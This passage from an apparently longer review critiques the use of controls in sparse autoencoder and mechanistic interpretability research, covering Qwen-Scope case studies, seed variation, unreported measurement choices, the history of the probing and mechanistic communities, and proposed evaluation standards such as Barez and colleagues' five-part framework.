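| Known answer | Ravichander and colleagues, 2020: artificial strings | Planted features or circuits | Occasional: MIB |

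The one routine control helps a practitioner decide whether to use an SAE or something simpler. Most of the rarer controls test whether an interpretation is correct, which matters more to someone who wants to understand the network. Later audits have added some of the missing controls. For example, Chanin included SAEs with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder when checking SAEBench's scores against planted features.

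Developers of dictionaries have also changed their training methods to address known failures. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team used a version of the Matryoshka objective because it reduces feature absorption. This may well improve the latents, but users still need controls to check whether a particular latent's label is accurate.

### Two uses of latents in Qwen-Scope

In one case study, *Qwen-Scope* examines a Qwen model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked latents by how active they were on the faulty answer and suppressed a highly active one associated with Chinese, after which the mixing stopped. The team takes this latent to be responsible for the fault, but the case study lacks a control needed to establish that.

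The case study reports no comparison with other edits. Suppressing another equally active latent would test whether the Chinese latent in particular was responsible, and telling the model to answer only in English would show whether the SAE was needed to fix the problem. The team presents the case as an illustration and separately fine-tunes models to reduce language mixing.

*Qwen-Scope* also uses latents to compare benchmarks without running many models on them. It records which latents are active at the last token of each test question and treats each latent as a "micro-capability". A benchmark is redundant if most of its questions activate the same latents, and two benchmarks test similar abilities if they activate similar sets of latents.

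However, an active latent may not correspond to an ability, since Chen and colleagues found that few active latents had any measurable effect when changed alone. Questions with similar wording will activate similar latents in almost any dictionary, including a random one. The team could check for this by repeating the analysis with a frozen random encoder. If the same benchmarks still looked redundant, the learned latents would have added nothing to that result.

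*Qwen-Scope* does better at testing latents on data from a second distribution. It tests whether latents found with toxic English text also detect toxic text in other languages. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent would have failed such a test.

### Seeds

*Qwen-Scope* contains two SAEs for each layer of seven models, or 544 in total. The two SAEs for a layer differ in how many latents can be active at once and, for two of the models, also in their total number of latents. The team does not describe any SAE as a repeat of another with a new random seed. Noël reports that public sets of dictionaries generally vary width, sparsity and seed together, so a user who finds a latent missing from one SAE cannot tell which one is the reason.

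Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different seed, often fewer than half of the latents recur, and that few comparisons of SAE designs have properly accounted for this. The latents that do recur tend to activate often and have clear meanings, so case studies of them may be safer than studies of rare latents.

When each design is trained only once, the random seed can also determine which one seems best. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores for every run. Only seven scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine others, including SAEBench's original probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

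Releasing every SAE with several seeds would take a lot of compute, but a partial check that adds a second seed for one layer of each Qwen model would require only seven SAEs beyond the 544. Users could then see what share of latents recur across seeds in each model, and perhaps which kinds do.

### Choices that reports leave out

Easily overlooked choices can change a result as much as the choice of dictionary. The first token of a text often has an unusually large activation that SAEs reconstruct badly. For one released Gemma Scope dictionary, Noël found that including this token lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. Always predicting the average activation would score 0.

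Developers exclude massive activations, but they don't always use a rule that others can reproduce. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that both Gemma releases exclude fixed kinds of tokens, such as start-of-text tokens. The Qwen team instead removed activations above a certain size but did not specify the threshold, so anyone who wants to reproduce its reconstruction scores has to guess which activations to leave out.

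A latent is active on many tokens, so researchers who ablate it also have to choose where to measure the effect. Most use the token where the latent is most active. Noël points out that this token depends on the SAE. Among six Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, matched latents had the same top token in only 30 to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. If ablating two matched latents has different effects, the reason may be that the researcher measured them on different tokens.

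To separate the two explanations, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five, and ablated the latents one at a time. When each SAE was measured at its own top tokens, 7.6% of the variation in the effects came from latents that behaved differently across SAEs. At shared tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. On a second model, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with a different rule for choosing the shared tokens.

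These shares are small. Differences between the tokens on which the same latent was active accounted for 67.4% of the variation, so a single importance score for a latent mostly reflects which tokens the researcher measured it on. The SAEs were small and both models were Gemma models, so the exact figures may not hold for larger SAEs or other model families.

Noël also checked five papers that ablate single latents. Only *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported where it measured the effect, which was at one hand-picked token. None reported dividing the effect by the size of the edit, although this can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison of rarely active latents, a trained SAE's latents seemed to matter less than a random dictionary's, with a typical effect ratio of 0.68. After Noël divided each effect by the size of its edit, the ratio was 1.69 in the trained SAE's favour.

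### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, attribute much of the neglect of earlier work to the separate histories of two research communities. Researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an image classifier. When mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models in 2021, they took up questions and methods that the language processing researchers had already developed.

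Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many researchers in the older interpretability community did not know about this work. Reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who followed them could miss control tasks, description length and amnesic probing, which probing researchers had published by then.

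Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example of forgotten earlier work is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input. A widely read guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had used it in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also class SAEs as unsupervised linear probes, which are open to many of the criticisms of probing.

Their evidence is a selection of examples and social media posts, not a count of citations, so it shows that researchers reinvented methods but not how often. They also simplify one of the lessons when they write, citing Zhang and Bowman, that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. That study found this when probing for neighbouring words, but not for parts of speech.

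*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account and includes the other side's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered insight that earlier methods had not. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but these explanations can still fail in ways that earlier methods did.

### Worry about methods, and what it changes

Interpretability researchers do worry about their methods, even if they have missed controls. Christopher Potts, a linguist who helped create AxBench, thinks they agonise over methods and minor setbacks more than researchers in any other part of AI. He thinks this is because the field is still working out its goals, and he does not accept that it is in worse shape than the others. He contrasts it with post-training research, where contradictory results led no one to declare a crisis.

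Potts also thinks the worry had little effect for a long time. He says SAEs dominated the field from May 2024 to March 2025, and recalls that most negative evaluations did little to change opinion until influential supporters of SAEs began to voice doubts. He favours benchmarks partly because an outsider's idea can get attention if it scores well. Benchmarks would also help explain why simple baselines became routine before other controls. They list the baselines in the same table as the SAE, where readers easily see them, but nothing in the table shows that a random-label test is missing. Potts is not a neutral observer, since AxBench, which he co-authored, is one of the negative evaluations he has in mind.

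Differences in compute explain some of the remaining differences. A linear probe needs only activations and labels, whereas an untrained-network control requires training a new SAE. Lieberum and colleagues name the cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs as a barrier for researchers outside industry. Researchers often cannot repeat a finding on a network trained from another seed, because most developers release a network from only one seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) recommends the openly available Pythia and OLMo 2 model families for such work. Shuffling labels takes almost no compute, so compute cannot explain why that control is missing.

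### Probing researchers forget too

The separation between communities cannot be the whole explanation either, because researchers also overlook improvements within their own tradition. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers since 2024 that cited older work on erasure but mentioned neither mean projection (available since 2022) nor LEACE (available since 2023). They found 125 that cited iterative projection and 59 that cited amnesic probing.

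Some of the 125 papers may cite the outdated method only as background. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that others used it, but they do not say how many, and they do not give the total number of citing papers. Still, a correction can evidently go unnoticed even when it addresses the same method in the same literature.

### What newer standards ask for

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim and test at least one. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they audited had a section on such assumptions or a test that, by their criteria, could have proved the claim false. Four, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did not discuss the assumptions at all. The criteria were strict. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence that their name circuit was incomplete and reported what they found, but Lin and Liu still counted their paper as having no such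 test.

A second audit covered 30 papers, and again none had a dedicated section. But the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show what a paper's methods section contains.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a shared platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for their own paper. Under this proposal, guidelines would develop from what reviewers learn there. Such a platform could have helped with the erasure methods by showing the later corrections to readers who looked up iterative projection.

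Barez and colleagues offer the most detailed standard in their November 2026 survey. They want researchers to evaluate an interpretation in five respects:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance scores that a method assigns to components match the measured effects of changing them.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the chosen components account for.
- Stability is whether the finding survives new seeds, other settings and paraphrased inputs.
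- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether people who see the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't.

This framework includes several controls from probing research. Researchers should compare each ablation, and each test of a circuit alone, with the same test on random components of matched size. They should also include baselines such as random directions, principal components, single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. They should report the results for all five respects, including the unfavourable ones.

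The proposed measures still need care. Let s(S, B) be the average effect of changing components S on behaviour B. Then

specificity = |s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose an ablation lowers performance by 4 points on the target and by 1 point on each control. With one control behaviour, the specificity is 4/5, or 0.8. With four, it is 4/8, or 0.5, although the ablation is no less specific. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same control behaviours. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only reasonable ones and that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies.

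The survey's advice also differs by method. For probes, it recommends control tasks with random labels and comparison with probes trained on random representations. For SAEs and circuits, neither the five-part framework nor the list of recommended baselines includes shuffled labels or an untrained network. Saphra and Elazar, who know the probing research, co-wrote the survey, so unfamiliarity with that research cannot be the reason. A researcher could follow all the advice on SAEs without learning whether the same analysis would also succeed on a random network.
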